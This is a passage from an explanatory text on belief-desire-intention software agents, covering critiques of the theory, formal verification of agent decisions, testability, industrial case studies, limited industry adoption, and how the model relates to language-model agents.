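The last objection, raised in several reviews of Wooldridge's book, is that the theory has little to do with the programs people build. Edmonds, in a 2002 review also titled *Reasoning about Rational Agents*, praises the book as a clear introduction but attacks its argument. Edmonds divides the BDI approach into three strands: a philosophical account of human planning, taken almost entirely from Bratman; the BDI logics; and the working programs. Edmonds argues that Bratman's account inspired the logics only in outline and that the programs draw little on the logics, so only an analogy unites the strands.

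Much of this is accurate, and Edmonds notes that Wooldridge himself had lamented the weak link between the logics and the programs. But Edmonds does not mention the attempts to close the gap by starting from the programs, such as Rao's AgentSpeak(L).

Edmonds's more damaging charge is that the logic is not useful. The book's few proofs follow simply from its definitions, and none gives a useful result about how agents behave. Wooldridge discusses using LORA to specify, implement and verify agents, but Edmonds reads him as conceding in each case that this is impractical for systems large enough to matter. Edmonds credits the book for this candour but thinks a novice could still finish it believing that the approach was close to success.

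Other reviewers report similar concessions. Allen notes that Wooldridge acknowledges LORA is difficult to implement on a machine because of how it defines its terms. Andrew (2002), in a third review, *Reasoning about Rational Agents*, explains that LORA combines so many specialised logics that there is little hope of finding a complete set of axioms, from which every valid statement of the logic could be proved. Andrew is still much warmer about the book, and repeats its assurance that such methods helped control a space probe and run automatic trading on the Internet. But Andrew also thinks the theory would need "some imaginative development" to get that far, so the probe is stronger evidence for BDI programs than for the logic.

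Edmonds compares Wooldridge's vision of specifying, building and checking software in logic with David Hilbert's early twentieth-century plan to put all of mathematics on a mechanical footing, much of which Kurt Gödel and others proved impossible. The comparison is only partly fair. Wooldridge and Ciancarini accept that no computer can directly execute specifications in a logic as expressive as ordinary first-order logic, for the same kind of reason that defeated Hilbert's plan. But simpler logics avoid this problem, and researchers have written languages that run specifications in them. Edmonds's main evidence is that, as of 2002, every multi-agent system Edmonds knew of that was built purely from prior principles had trouble growing, which was a good reason for doubt but not a proof.

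Another weak point is validation, or checking that the theory describes agents correctly. Edmonds objects that Wooldridge presents BDI logics as powerful tools for validation, when their precision does not help with it. The rule about valve 32 has an exact meaning in the logic, but an engineer can only find out whether it is the right rule by watching a plant. Edmonds also finds almost nothing in the book about how agents learn or update their beliefs, although every prediction from beliefs depends on this.

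This objection applies mainly to using rationality as a specification, since that is the use Wooldridge claims for LORA. It does not affect the more modest practice of writing programs with plans, goals and stored facts, and Edmonds agrees that the BDI analogy can guide programmers and that languages built around it might help them produce software. In the panel discussion, Pollack had proposed a test for formal work that BDI researchers could accept without giving up on theory. She wanted such work to accompany the algorithms that agents run, and thought it unlikely to have much impact unless it supported particular ones. Russell and Subramanian's proofs about the mail sorter meet this test because each applies to a sequence of procedures that a programmer could install, but most of the theorems about ideal believers do not meet it.

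## Can an agent's decisions be verified or tested?

Pollack wanted formal work to support the algorithms that agents run. Theories of belief and intention come closest to doing this in verification, which establishes that a program meets its specification. If the router stores its beliefs and intentions explicitly, a computer can search every situation the program could reach for one in which it books a carrier it believes is closed. If the search finds none, the engineer has proved that the program itself never does this.

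### From a specification to a program

Engineers would have less to verify if they could derive a correct program directly from its specification. Most developers do this by hand, through refinement. They split the specification into smaller ones until each is simple enough to code, and justify each step, usually informally. This works well for a compiler, because a procedure's pre-condition and post-condition suggest how to write it. An agent that runs indefinitely has no post-condition, and a description of its ongoing behaviour is much less helpful for writing the code. Wooldridge and Ciancarini reported that researchers had only just begun to study refinement for agents.

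Another option is to run the specification itself. In Concurrent MetateM, a language based on temporal logic, each rule links a condition about the past or present to a consequence in the present or future. The agent compares its rules with a record of its history, and when a condition holds, the consequence becomes a commitment. Wooldridge and Ciancarini's example is an agent that controls a resource only one other agent may have at a time. Its rules amount to this:

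- If an agent asks for the resource, eventually give it to that agent.
- Do not give it to an agent that has not asked since last receiving it.
- Never give it to two agents at the same time.

Suppose the resource is a loading bay, and vans from A and B request it at the same moment. The controller has to serve both but not together, so it gives A the bay now and B the bay later, without an explicit instruction to queue them. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so the controller could keep B's van waiting until midnight. The rules also don't cover vans leaving the bay, so the controller could send B's van in while A's is still unloading. Running a specification directly avoids refinement errors, but it doesn't fix omissions in the specification itself.

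Reasoning with rules at run time is also slow. Automatic synthesis does the reasoning in advance, by trying to construct a set of states in which the specification holds and turning it into a program. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed that both the running time of their method and the size of the program it produces grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. If the time were 2^(2^n) steps for a specification of length n, a length of 5 would take about 4 billion steps and a length of 7 about 3 × 10^38. Writing the program first and checking it afterwards is more practical for most agents.

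### How a model checker examines an agent

One way to check a program is to describe its behaviour as a set of logical statements and prove that they imply the specification. Researchers have done this for Shoham's agent language and Concurrent MetateM, which are both simple enough to describe this way. However, proofs are hard to find in a logic that combines time and belief.

Model checking tests whether a property always holds by automatically exploring every reachable state of a system, which avoids the search for a proof. For one common temporal logic, the time this takes is proportional to the number of states. Rao and Georgeff found that an efficient algorithm still exists when the logic also includes belief, desire and intention. Their algorithm needs a map of the worlds that an agent believes in, desires and intends, and without a grounded semantics there is no clear way to derive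 that map from an arbitrary program.

In the early 2000s, Rafael Bordini, Michael Fisher, Willem Visser and Michael Wooldridge avoided the problem by starting from AgentSpeak, a language that already stores beliefs and intentions as data. They restricted it to finitely many states and translated its programs into the input languages of existing model checkers.

A later checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), works on the agent program itself. It builds on Java PathFinder, a special version of the software that runs Java programs. Whenever a program could continue in more than one way, for example because two threads could run in either order, Java PathFinder tries each possibility. The agent's interpreter is a Java program, so exploring every run of the interpreter also explores every run of the agent. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based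 Autonomous Systems*, define the terms that an engineer can use in a property:

| Statement | When it is true |
|---|---|
| The agent believes f | The agent's own program can look up or derive f from its beliefs |
| The agent has the goal f | f is among the agent's stored goals |
| The agent intends f | f is a stored goal, and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| The agent does f | f was the last action to change the environment, and this agent performed it |

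An engineer combines these with words such as "always" and "eventually". For the router, a sensible property is that whenever it books B, it believes B's depot is open. The AgentSpeak plan for sending a parcel with B tests whether the depot is open, then gets a label, then books. A checker would explore it like this:

1. The router believes that B is open and adopts the plan.
2. In each later cycle, news that B has shut either arrives or does not, so the checker follows both branches.
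3. If no news arrives, the router prints the label and books B, and the property holds.
4. If the news arrives during printing, the router records that B is shut and then books B anyway, because Jason tests the condition only when it chooses the plan. The property fails, and the checker reports the steps that led there.

The programmer can make booking a subgoal with its own plan, which tests the depot again. This version passes with one parcel but can fail with two. The router may choose the booking plan for parcel 17, spend the next cycle on parcel 18, and receive the news before it returns to parcel 17. Ordinary testing would find either fault only if a message happened to arrive in the right cycle.

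### Checking choices without modelling the world

The checker still needs a source of perceptions for the agent. Dennis and colleagues argue that nobody can exhaustively verify an autonomous system together with its real environment, because a simple model of the environment may be far from reality and a detailed one is too hard to check. They instead verify the agent's choices given its beliefs. They replace the usual safety property, that nothing bad ever happens, with the property that the agent never believes something bad is happening and never deliberately chooses an option it believes is unsafe. The checker then needs only a list of the perceptions that could reach the agent, and it tries every combination.

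Their simplest example is a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried after an earthquake. Each time the robot consults its sensors, AJPF tries both possible results. It proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. It also proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, the robot will eventually believe it has been in all nine squares.

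These results hold no matter how the world behaves, so they cannot show that the robot searches properly. Its program records that it is in a new square just before sending the command to move. A robot with a broken motor would therefore believe it had searched the grid even though it had never left its first square, and both properties would still hold. Likewise, an agent that cannot detect danger would never choose anything it believed to be dangerous, but it could still choose something that was.

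Dennis and colleagues deal with this by stating their assumptions about the world separately. They assume that the sensors detect a person exactly when the robot is in the same square, that the robot is always where it believes it is, and that the person stays still. From these assumptions, an automatic prover shows that the robot eventually finds the person. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the robot and the person could keep missing each other. An engineer can at least see these assumptions and question them, whereas in a conventional model they might be hidden in the code.

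The method also works for teams. Dennis and colleagues checked separately that the searching robot reports anyone it finds and that a second robot, which lifts rubble, responds to such a report. If messages always arrive, these results imply that when the first robot finds someone, the second eventually believes that the person is free. The checker doesn't have to explore the two robots together, which would involve far more states. In another version, the second robot keeps lifting until its sensors show that the rubble is clear. That may never happen, so nobody can prove that the robot frees the person, but AJPF proved that it eventually intends to, or already believes the person is free.

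### A vehicle joins a platoon

The most detailed case concerns platoons, which are lines of vehicles travelling close together. A professional driver controls the first vehicle and software controls the rest. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning*, verified the decisions of a vehicle that joins or leaves. To join in the middle, it follows these steps:

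1. It asks the platoon's leader for a place in front of a particular vehicle.
2. The leader tells that vehicle to drop back, and sends its agreement once the gap is open.
3. The joining vehicle's human driver changes lane.
4. The software takes over the speed and closes up on the vehicle ahead.
5. Once it is close enough, the software takes over the steering and reports to the leader.
6. The leader has the gap behind the new member closed and confirms that it has joined.

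Each vehicle's decisions come from a program in Gwendolen, a belief-desire-intention language designed for verification. If the leader withdraws its agreement halfway through, the conditions of the first plan hold again, so the agent gives the controls back to the driver and sends a new request. Kamali and colleagues used AJPF to prove properties such as these:

- The vehicle never starts to change lane if it never believes that the leader has agreed.
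- It never switches on automatic speed control if it never believes that it has changed lane.
- It never switches on automatic steering if it never believes that it is close enough to the vehicle ahead.
- If the leader agrees to its request and it is not yet in the right lane, it eventually starts to change lane.

The last property is necessary because a vehicle that did nothing would satisfy the others.

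The agent has 28 beliefs, 14 actions or messages and 12 goals. Checking it against every combination of messages and perceptions, as was done with the rescue robot, would have taken too long. Kamali and colleagues therefore wrote small models of how the other vehicles and the vehicle's own controls would realistically respond. The resulting map of the agent's behaviour had 1,396 states and 2,361 transitions, and checking took around 20 minutes. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) had reported around 12 hours in a preprint, a figure that the 2017 paper's conclusion still repeats for some properties. Limiting the input to realistic responses makes checking feasible, but it doesn't show how the agent would handle input that nobody anticipated.

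AJPF was too slow to check a whole platoon and could not handle time limits. Kamali and colleagues therefore removed the agent's internal beliefs and intentions from the map of its states, keeping only its inputs and outputs, and merged equivalent states until 34 remained. From this they built a model by hand for Uppaal, a checker for systems with clocks. In under three seconds, Uppaal showed that in a platoon of a leader and three other vehicles, the leader agrees to a request to join only after the gap has opened, and that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds.

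The verification could be split because no requirement mixed belief with time, as "believes within five seconds" would. For the AJPF check, the time limits were removed from the models of the agent's surroundings. Removing them only adds possible runs, so a property that holds in every run without the limits also holds in every run that respects them.

The first model of the surroundings mistakenly reported every lane change as successful, which hid the fact that the agent had no plans for a driver who failed to change lane. Formal verification could not reveal the gap, but a run in a driving simulator did. Kamali and colleagues then corrected the model and the agent. This is a good reason to simulate an agent even after verifying it, since a checker explores only the events included in the model.

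The verified program also lacks two procedures for delayed messages, one to keep the platoon safe during a short delay and one to dissolve it after a long one. Adding them increased the number of states so much that AJPF could not verify any property. Message delays are among the situations where a safety engineer would most want a proof. A follow-up, *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018), extended the work in another direction, adding the vehicles' positions while keeping the earlier results for the parts that had not changed.

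### Too many paths to test

Most engineers test software instead of proving things about it. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, asked how many tests a belief-desire-intention program needs. They counted the paths through a program, each a complete sequence of steps, including any failures. They chose this strict standard because an agent's history can affect how a plan turns out. For example, a router that has already paid B when it switches to A is in a different position from one that has not paid B.

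Suppose the router can deliver a parcel using a plan with three actions or a plan with two. It may try either plan first, and if any action fails, it tries the other plan.

| Plan it tries first | Succeeds at once | Fails, then the other plan succeeds | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions | 1 path | 3 paths | 3 × 2 = 6 paths |
| Two actions | 1 path | 2 paths | 2 × 3 = 6 paths |

This makes 19 paths for five actions, compared with seven without the second attempt. Winikoff and Cranefield had expected recovery from failure to add paths, but it added far more than they expected. A program with 62 actions has about 25 trillion paths, and trying each one once at a thousand tests a second would take nearly 800 years. They concluded that testing is probably not a feasible way to assure a whole program of this kind.

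In *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, Winikoff (2017) repeated the analysis with a weaker standard, which requires only that tests take every branch in the program at least once. He compared the results with procedures of the same size in which about 1% of the statements handle errors, a realistic share. The last column gives the most tests that such a procedure could need.

| Actions in the agent program | Paths | Tests to take every branch | Most tests for a procedure of the same size |
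|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 2 × 10^13 | 141 | 122 |
| 363 | 4 × 10^107 | 6,391 | 1,801 |
| 776 | 9 × 10^157 | 1,585 | 6,940 |
| 627 | 1 × 10^185 | 10,777 | 4,362 |

A team could run 141 tests in an afternoon, so the revision is much more encouraging. Winikoff still concludes that agent programs are harder to test than procedures, although the procedure needed more tests in one of the four cases. Covering every branch is also only the accepted minimum, and it doesn't guarantee that the tests will find every fault. In the small example, a few tests could cover every branch without including the particular failure that makes the router pay two carriers.

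The compared programs are equal in size but do not do equal work. A procedure that recovered from failure in as many ways as a 62-action agent would be much longer than 62 statements and have many more paths. In a later talk, *30 Years of Engineering Multi-Agent Systems*, Winikoff (2025) described goals and plans as a compact way of expressing many possible behaviours. The large counts therefore reflect the flexibility that designers wanted from a plan library, but testers still have to deal with them.

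A model checker copes better because it explores states rather than paths. If three different failures leave the router with the same beliefs, goals and intentions, the checker continues from that state only once. This saves less work when an agent remembers more of its history, because fewer paths end in identical states. In 2014, Winikoff and Cranefield thought that formal methods for agents were not yet ready for real applications, and AJPF's trouble with message delays supports that view.

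### Verifying only the decision layer

One response is to keep the part that needs verifying small. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, recommend using a belief-desire-intention agent for a robot's main decisions and restricting machine learning to narrower jobs, such as recognising objects. Their example, which they had not built, is a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. An inspector could ask why the rover cannot go to a certain point, and the agent would try out the instruction internally and answer that the point is too close to a storage drum. Such answers would complement a proof by letting an inspector who cannot read temporal logic ask about particular cases.

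Recent work applies the same idea to language-model agents, in which a large language model chooses actions by calling tools in a loop. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), verifiers can treat the language model as a component that might return any answer, much as Dennis and colleagues treated the robot's sensors, and check the explicit workflow around it. The workflow's states record the task, the agent's memory and its tool calls. Verifiers might check that the agent never opens an account before the user has logged in. If this property holds whatever the model answers, the surrounding code is blocking the bad choices. This result is useful for safety but does not show that the model chooses well. When a property cannot be guaranteed, probabilistic model checking can calculate the chance of reaching an unsafe state.

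Other researchers are improving the simulations that expose missing plans. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) connects the events in an agent's reasoning cycle to a simulator that advances from one event to the next.

### From an agent's choices to the whole system

A proof about an agent's choices supports only part of the case that the system is safe. For a lane change into a platoon to be safe, several other things have to be true:

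| Requirement | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The vehicle starts to change lane only if it believes that the leader has agreed | AJPF's check of the program that controls the vehicle |
| The leader agrees only when the gap is open | Uppaal's check of a simplified model |
| The leader really did agree, and the agreement still stands | An assumption that communication is reliable |
| The vehicles hold the gap, and the driver steers into it | Control engineering, simulation and tests with small outdoor vehicles |

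The third row is the weakest. Kamali and colleagues did not model communication failures, reasoning that a platoon dissolves when communication becomes unreliable. But the procedure for dissolving it after a long delay is one of the two missing from the verified program.

Checking agents one at a time can also miss emergent behaviour, such as the queue at machine M10. Engineers can look for such problems by checking a model of the whole group, as Kamali and colleagues did with four vehicles. This is feasible only if they leave out most of each agent's reasoning.

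The proof still helps when something goes wrong. If a verified vehicle moves into a gap that has closed, and the events leading up to the move were among those the checker explored, investigators can rule out that the vehicle changed lane without believing it had permission. They can focus on whether that belief was false, whether the leader agreed too early, or whether the vehicles failed to hold the gap.

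## Has the approach worked in practice?

A model checker can prove that a router never books a carrier it believes to be closed, but it can't show that designing the router as an agent was worthwhile. That would require comparing agent projects with conventional ones on cost, reliability or results. Jennings had no such comparison in 2000. Wooldridge and Jennings (1999) had called the evidence "purely anecdotal" in *Software Engineering with Agents*. They expected proof of the benefits to arrive in time but thought a tenfold improvement unlikely. They also admitted that developers could probably have built many agent systems just as easily without agents.

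### Mistakes that agent developers made

Most of their article is a list of eighteen pitfalls. One is using too much AI. Developers often justify a project by the agent's intelligence, so they fill the agent with experimental planners, theorem provers and natural-language interfaces until nobody can use it. Wooldridge and Jennings advise starting with very little AI and adding more once the system is useful. They quote the AI researcher Oren Etzioni's estimate that intelligent agents are "99% computer science and 1% AI". The first version of the parcel router could compare two stored estimates, and a later version could learn better ones. Other developers used too little AI and called any distributed program an agent, which disappointed buyers and made programmers cynical.

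Newcomers also tend to turn everything into an agent, even addition and subtraction. The work of managing the agents and passing messages between them soon outweighs any benefit. According to Wooldridge and Jennings, people often regard a system with more than ten agents as large. OASIS ran 70 or 80, but nearly all were copies of a single design, the aircraft agent.

Agents that interact too freely cause the emergent behaviour that Jennings later warned about. Wooldridge and Jennings think one request and one reply are enough for many applications. Even that may not prevent every problem. For example, three jobs all queued for machine M10.

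The most basic mistake is to forget that agents are software. Building an agent system involves a lot of experimenting, which tempts developers to skip requirements, design and testing. Agents also run in parallel, so they are prone to the well-known faults of parallel programs, such as deadlock. Suppose one warehouse agent reserves the loading bay and waits for a van, while another reserves the van and waits for the bay. Both will wait forever because each is sensibly sticking to its intention.

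### British Telecom's quotations

Wooldridge and Jennings illustrated their advice with ADEPT, a project to manage the process by which British Telecom (BT) quoted a price for installing a customer's network. Jennings, Faratin and colleagues describe the design in detail in *Implementing a Business Process Management System Using ADEPT* (2000). They simplified the real process, which had 38 tasks and nine branching points. BT had to check the customer's identity, find out what the customer wanted, confirm that it was legal, and often send a surveyor before designing and pricing the network.

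Six of the system's nine agents represented BT's departments, with separate agents for the customer service offices in London and Edinburgh. The other three represented outside firms that competed to vet customers. The agents negotiated with one another for services. In one example, the London office would pay up to 20 for a service from the design department, which would accept no less than 18. Neither knew the other's limit, but they could agree on any price in between.

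The designers avoided some of the pitfalls. The 1999 article describes a version with an agent for every employee, but the 2000 design has one for each department. The surveying department already had software that planned its surveyors' routes and overtime, and Jennings and colleagues found it more efficient for one agent to use that software than for each surveyor's agent to negotiate separately. For services that every quotation needed, one contract covered many uses, such as 50 customer checks, so the agents did not have to negotiate each time.

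Jennings and colleagues say that nobody could have built such a robust and flexible system with the workflow software then available. They did not build a conventional version for comparison because they estimated that it would take several person-years. That is a fair reason, and it helps explain why such comparisons are rare. But even if they were right about the workflow products of the 1990s, a team of programmers might have built an equally robust and flexible system without those products or agents.

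The system was also a prototype, and BT was planning field trials for the following year. Wooldridge and Jennings concede that the project needed stronger evaluation, especially of what the agents added. The system's drawbacks are better documented. Managers could find it harder to follow a quotation through the system, so the team built a tool that displayed the agents' negotiations and the progress of each task. The negotiation strategies needed a lot of tuning, and the designers relied partly on trial and error.

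### Agents at NASA

Some of the field's best-known examples come from space operations. In *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems*, Winikoff (2012) begins a list of demonstrated applications with early work that used PRS to diagnose faults in the space shuttle, but he gives no measurements for it.

In May 1999, NASA's Remote Agent controlled the Deep Space 1 probe during a short experiment, making plans, carrying them out and responding to simulated faults. It combined a planner with separate programs for execution and diagnosis, so it was not strictly a BDI program. A timing error between parallel threads stopped it partway through, and it completed the remaining objectives a few days later. The experiment showed that an agent could run a spacecraft and that the warning about parallel software was justified. Winikoff quotes researchers who analysed the Remote Agent's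 code as saying that verification was "critical to its acceptance by science mission managers".

The most useful measurements come from Mission Control in Houston, where flight controllers exchange files with the International Space Station. The controllers also maintained a copy of the station's file system on the ground by copying files manually and carrying them between networks on USB sticks. *NASA's OCA Mirroring System* (Sierhuis, Clancey and colleagues) describes the agents that took over this job in 2008. The team first simulated the controllers' existing work, then simulated it with agents. Three developers turned the simulated agents into a working system in a month.

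The simulation predicted that copying would fall from about 6% of a controller's shift to 0.4%. In the first five months, the system copied 19,711 files, and a controller had to step in for about 14% of them. Assuming that each of these took as long as copying a file by hand, Sierhuis and colleagues calculated the actual share as 0.4% + 14% of 6%, or 1.24%. This is a 79% saving, compared with the predicted 93%. In an eight-hour shift, copying would take 6 minutes instead of 29.

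These numbers compare the agents with a person carrying a USB stick, so they measure the value of automating the job, and a conventional program might have saved just as much. Sierhuis and colleagues credit the agent design with making the system easier to rearrange. Security requirements forced them to change its layout several times in two years, and they could move agents between machines and networks without redesigning the rest. That benefit comes from dividing the system into independent parts that exchange messages.

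Only three of the nine agents used beliefs and rules to make decisions. The other six, which connected the system to existing programs such as Microsoft Word, were written in ordinary Java. Sierhuis and colleagues explain that BDI agents need a lot of computation, which is hard to justify for a component that makes no decisions. They recommend using a conventional language for any agent that only connects to another system.

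### Cardboard boxes and tired soldiers

In the 2000s the European research network AgentLink collected case studies to persuade cautious companies to try agents. *Crossing the agent technology chasm* (Munroe, Miller and colleagues, 2006) presents nine of them, including studies of oil shipping, insurance and chilled-water systems for the US Navy. In marketing, the "chasm" is the gap between enthusiasts, who buy a new technology for its promise, and the majority, who want to see its costs and benefits first.

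The case with the clearest business result is SCA Packaging, which makes cardboard boxes. The company wanted to hold less stock without delivering late. In 2001 the software firm Eurobios built a simulation of one of its plants, with agents representing the customers, sales staff and machines. SCA used it to decide whether to accept an order equal to about a fifth of the plant's volume from a customer with low profit margins. The simulation results supported taking the order and dropping an existing customer that paid more per box, because that customer's urgent Thursday orders led to expensive weekend work. Munroe and colleagues report that SCA's warehouse stock fell by over 35% while the company kept its delivery commitments.

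This is a good result for simulation, but it is only weak evidence for rational agents. The agents followed simple if-then rules copied from what the staff and machines did, because Eurobios preferred the staff's experience to sophisticated optimisation. The agents also didn't run the factory, and there was no similar plant without the simulation for comparison.

A project for the UK Ministry of Defence used BDI agents, written in a commercial language called JACK, to simulate how tiredness, heat or caffeine affects soldiers' decisions. A tired soldier's agent, for instance, might take longer to work out what was happening around it. The agents could hold a practically unlimited number of beliefs and pursue many plans at once, so the developers added delays to their decisions to make them more human. They checked the results against military experts' opinions and other models of human thinking.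 However, people without specialist knowledge found it hard to write tactics for the agents or to trace why the system behaved as it did.

Munroe and colleagues concluded that companies had adopted agents in only a few sectors, for narrowly focused applications. They also identified a difficulty in the approach itself. Agents are most suitable where several organisations deal with one another, such as along a supply chain, but all of those organisations must agree to take part, whereas a single company can adopt a new programming language alone.

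### Do agents make programmers more productive?

The most impressive figures come from a 2006 paper by Steve Benfield, Jim Hendrickson and Daniel Galanti. Winikoff quotes their finding that BDI technology raised developers' productivity by an average of 350% across a range of complex business applications, and by more than 500% for Java coding alone. A 350% increase means 4.5 times the output, so a nine-week job would take two weeks.

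Benfield and his co-authors worked for the company that sold the product, and Winikoff recommends some scepticism for that reason. He knew of no later research on the question and urged companies to repeat the work. The figures also apply to BDI technology as part of a larger business software package, so some of the gain may have come from the rest of the package.

A controlled experiment would give stronger evidence, and *Evaluation of a Conversation Management Toolkit for Multi Agent Programming* (2014) shows that researchers can run one. The experimenters randomly divided their subjects into two groups and gave one group a toolkit called ACRE for managing agents' conversations. In the paper's second experiment, the subjects were professional developers studying part-time for a master's degree, who had a week of classes in agent programming. The toolkit did not appear to add to the programmers'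 effort. Because both groups wrote agent programs, the study could not compare agent programming with conventional programming.

*The Multi-Agent Programming Contest* (Ahlbrecht, Dix and colleagues, 2020) describes the closest thing to such a comparison, a contest that began in 2005. Teams may use any programming language to write groups of agents that compete in a simulated world. In 2019, each team had ten agents on a grid. An agent could see only five squares in each direction and did not know its starting position. The agents had to find blocks, join them into specified shapes and deliver them while the obstacles kept changing.

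| Language | Team members | Hours of work | Lines of code | Points out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JaCaMo (agent platform) | 3 | 200 | 6,800 | 22 |
| Java | 3 | 300–400 | 5,500–6,300 | 15 |
| GOAL (agent language) | 3 | 200 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Jason (agent language) | 1 | 500–600 | 9,700 | 5 |

The team using JaCaMo, an agent platform built around the Jason language, won with the fewest hours, but another team using Jason came last. The Java team was new to the contest and still beat two teams that used agent languages. The winning team included people who had competed before, and it had added a planning program. With four teams and this many differences between them, nobody can separate the effect of the language from the effect of the people.

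The winning team's only defeat shows how much the agents' design mattered. Opposing agents crowded the delivery zone and stopped the winners' agents from getting their blocks through. The winners' agents then gave up the whole plan and destroyed the blocks they had collected. Ahlbrecht and colleagues estimate that starting again would take another 100 to 150 of the game's 500 steps. The agents had stored intentions but dropped far more than the situation required. An agent that was open-minded about its route and single-minded about its delivery could have kept the blocks and tried another delivery zone.

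Over a longer period, the results look better for agents, because dedicated agent platforms had won every contest since 2011. Ahlbrecht and colleagues suggest that some teams gained from entering repeatedly, but also that the platforms had matured. However, the organisers designed the tasks to reward cooperation between independent agents. In an earlier game about herding cows, one team beat the others by having each agent push a single cow, without cooperating. The organisers then changed the rules to keep the cows in herds. Speed also did not count in the contest, partly because agent languages ran less efficiently than conventional ones.

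After almost 15 years of running a programming contest, Ahlbrecht and colleagues concluded that they had not proved agent-based approaches clearly better than conventional programming. They add that a contest cannot test some possible advantages, such as easier maintenance or model checking. Companies would care most about those advantages over a program's lifetime, so the question remains open. Teams in the contest consistently found the debugging tools so poor that they often printed messages from their programs and read them afterwards.

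### Who used agent languages

Jennings expected agents to become a mainstream way of engineering software. Object-oriented programming had already become one. According to *Assessing the cognitive consequences of the object-oriented approach*, a review of research on that method, industry and academia accepted it in a very short time, and most of the experiments on its benefits came afterwards. The lack of measurements therefore cannot be the whole reason that agents failed to spread.

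Agent languages remained rare even among people who built agents. Winikoff reports a 2008 survey by Virginia and Frank Dignum that received 25 responses, mostly from academics. Ten of the projects used no agent platform. Seven used a platform developed by agent researchers, and possibly only two of these supported agents with explicit beliefs and goals. None used Jason. Because the sample was small, Winikoff also looked at the application papers at the field's main conference in 2012. None of the seven full papers used an agent programming language or an agent-oriented design method.

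Companies were losing interest in the conference too. Seven of its 14 sponsors in 2007 were companies, and in 2012 none were. Winikoff acknowledges that the financial crisis might explain some of this. He still advised his colleagues to stop designing new agent languages, advice he knew would be controversial.

More recent accounts are similar. *JS-son* (2020) quotes an expert report which found that popular academic tools such as Jason and JaCaMo "have not widely been adopted in practice". *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) described multi-agent systems as a field often considered niche, and noted that some of its platforms had fallen behind current engineering standards. Language models have since greatly increased interest in agents, but the new agents seldom use the older agent languages.

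Jennings's forecast was therefore wrong about the languages and design methods that his field developed. Agents succeeded in specialised markets, with well over a hundred known applications by the early 2010s, but that is far from mainstream use.

### Why industry chose something else

Researchers have offered several explanations, most commonly that the tools did not suit working programmers. *Implementing Agents in JavaScript* (2025) points out that AgentSpeak and related languages resemble Prolog, a logic programming language, while most programmers use languages such as JavaScript. It proposes bringing agents into JavaScript, even if some theoretical elegance is lost. *JS-son* adds that academic tools were not mature enough for companies and that the field largely ignored the trend towards higher-level languages. A team that adopted Jason would have had to learn a new way of thinking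 and a new syntax while working with poor debugging tools.

Agent languages were also weakest at flexible interaction, which Jennings had argued for and which was supposed to be agents' greatest strength. Winikoff observes that most agent languages support it only by letting agents send and receive messages. He compares this to the "goto" command in old programming languages, which jumps to another part of a program and makes the program hard to follow. The standard protocols were often too rigid as well. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) calls the approach of FIPA, the main standards body for agents, long outdated. FIPA's protocols cover only a few patterns of interaction and specify them by the order of the messages. If a protocol requires a carrier to send its price before its delivery date, a carrier that sends the date first has broken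 the protocol, even though the order makes no difference to the router.

As the web grew, companies connected their programs well enough without agents, using services that other programs call over a network through a published interface. Building a service requires no theory of belief or intention, and programs written in any language can call it. If two companies already agree on the format of a booking request, negotiation between their programs adds little unless the price or terms vary.

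Winikoff's explanation is that many applications did not need agents with goals and plans. The 2012 papers dealt with coordination problems, such as scheduling coast guard patrols with game theory. These systems chose actions by calculating which would be best, so they were closer to ideal rationality than most BDI programs. Their designers achieved this with mathematics and an ordinary programming language.

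Several of the field's ideas survived under other names. In the actor model, which is older than most agent languages, components keep their own state and communicate only by messages. Wooldridge and Jennings had criticised it for treating even trivial operations as separate agents, but programmers later used it for large systems that need many independent processes. Services also resemble agents. A carrier's booking service, for example, can refuse a request from a customer who has not paid, so by Wooldridge's test of who decides whether an action happens, it is closer to an agent than to an object.

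Even the idea of a persistent goal became common. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, lets an engineer declare that five copies of a program should be running. It repeatedly compares this target with the actual number and starts a replacement if a copy fails. Like the router that turned to carrier A when B's depot flooded, it keeps its goal after an action fails. Engineers can use it without calling the target a desire or Kubernetes an agent.

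## Does the model fit agents built on language models?

Most programs that people now call agents run on large language models. Suppose the owner of the parcel router rebuilt it on one. The owner would write a prompt, such as "deliver every parcel by the promised day as cheaply as possible", and describe tools for fetching carriers' prices, booking a collection and cancelling one. Ordinary code sends the prompt, the tool descriptions and each new order to the model, which returns either a final reply or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the code runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, repeating this until the model returns a final reply.

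This loop resembles Rao and Georgeff's, since the program keeps sensing, choosing and acting. But an engineer wrote the earlier router's plans, the conditions for using them and the rule for picking one. Here a trained model does all of that, and its information about today's parcels exists only as sentences in the text it receives.

The change removes a weakness of plan libraries. The old router could not hire a courier when both carriers were shut, because nobody had written a plan for that. A language model may well suggest a courier, and can hire one if it has a suitable tool. For the same reason, nobody can list in advance everything the new router might do. When the owner rewords the prompt or the tool descriptions, they have to watch the router to see how its behavior changes.

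### Is the engineering problem new?

In *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) keep the word "agent" but treat the engineering problem as new, because older methods for specifying agent systems assumed rational agents that pursue explicit goals through plans, with reasoning written by hand. In a language-model agent, the output of the reasoning component varies from run to run, and prompts and tool descriptions replace the hierarchy of goals.

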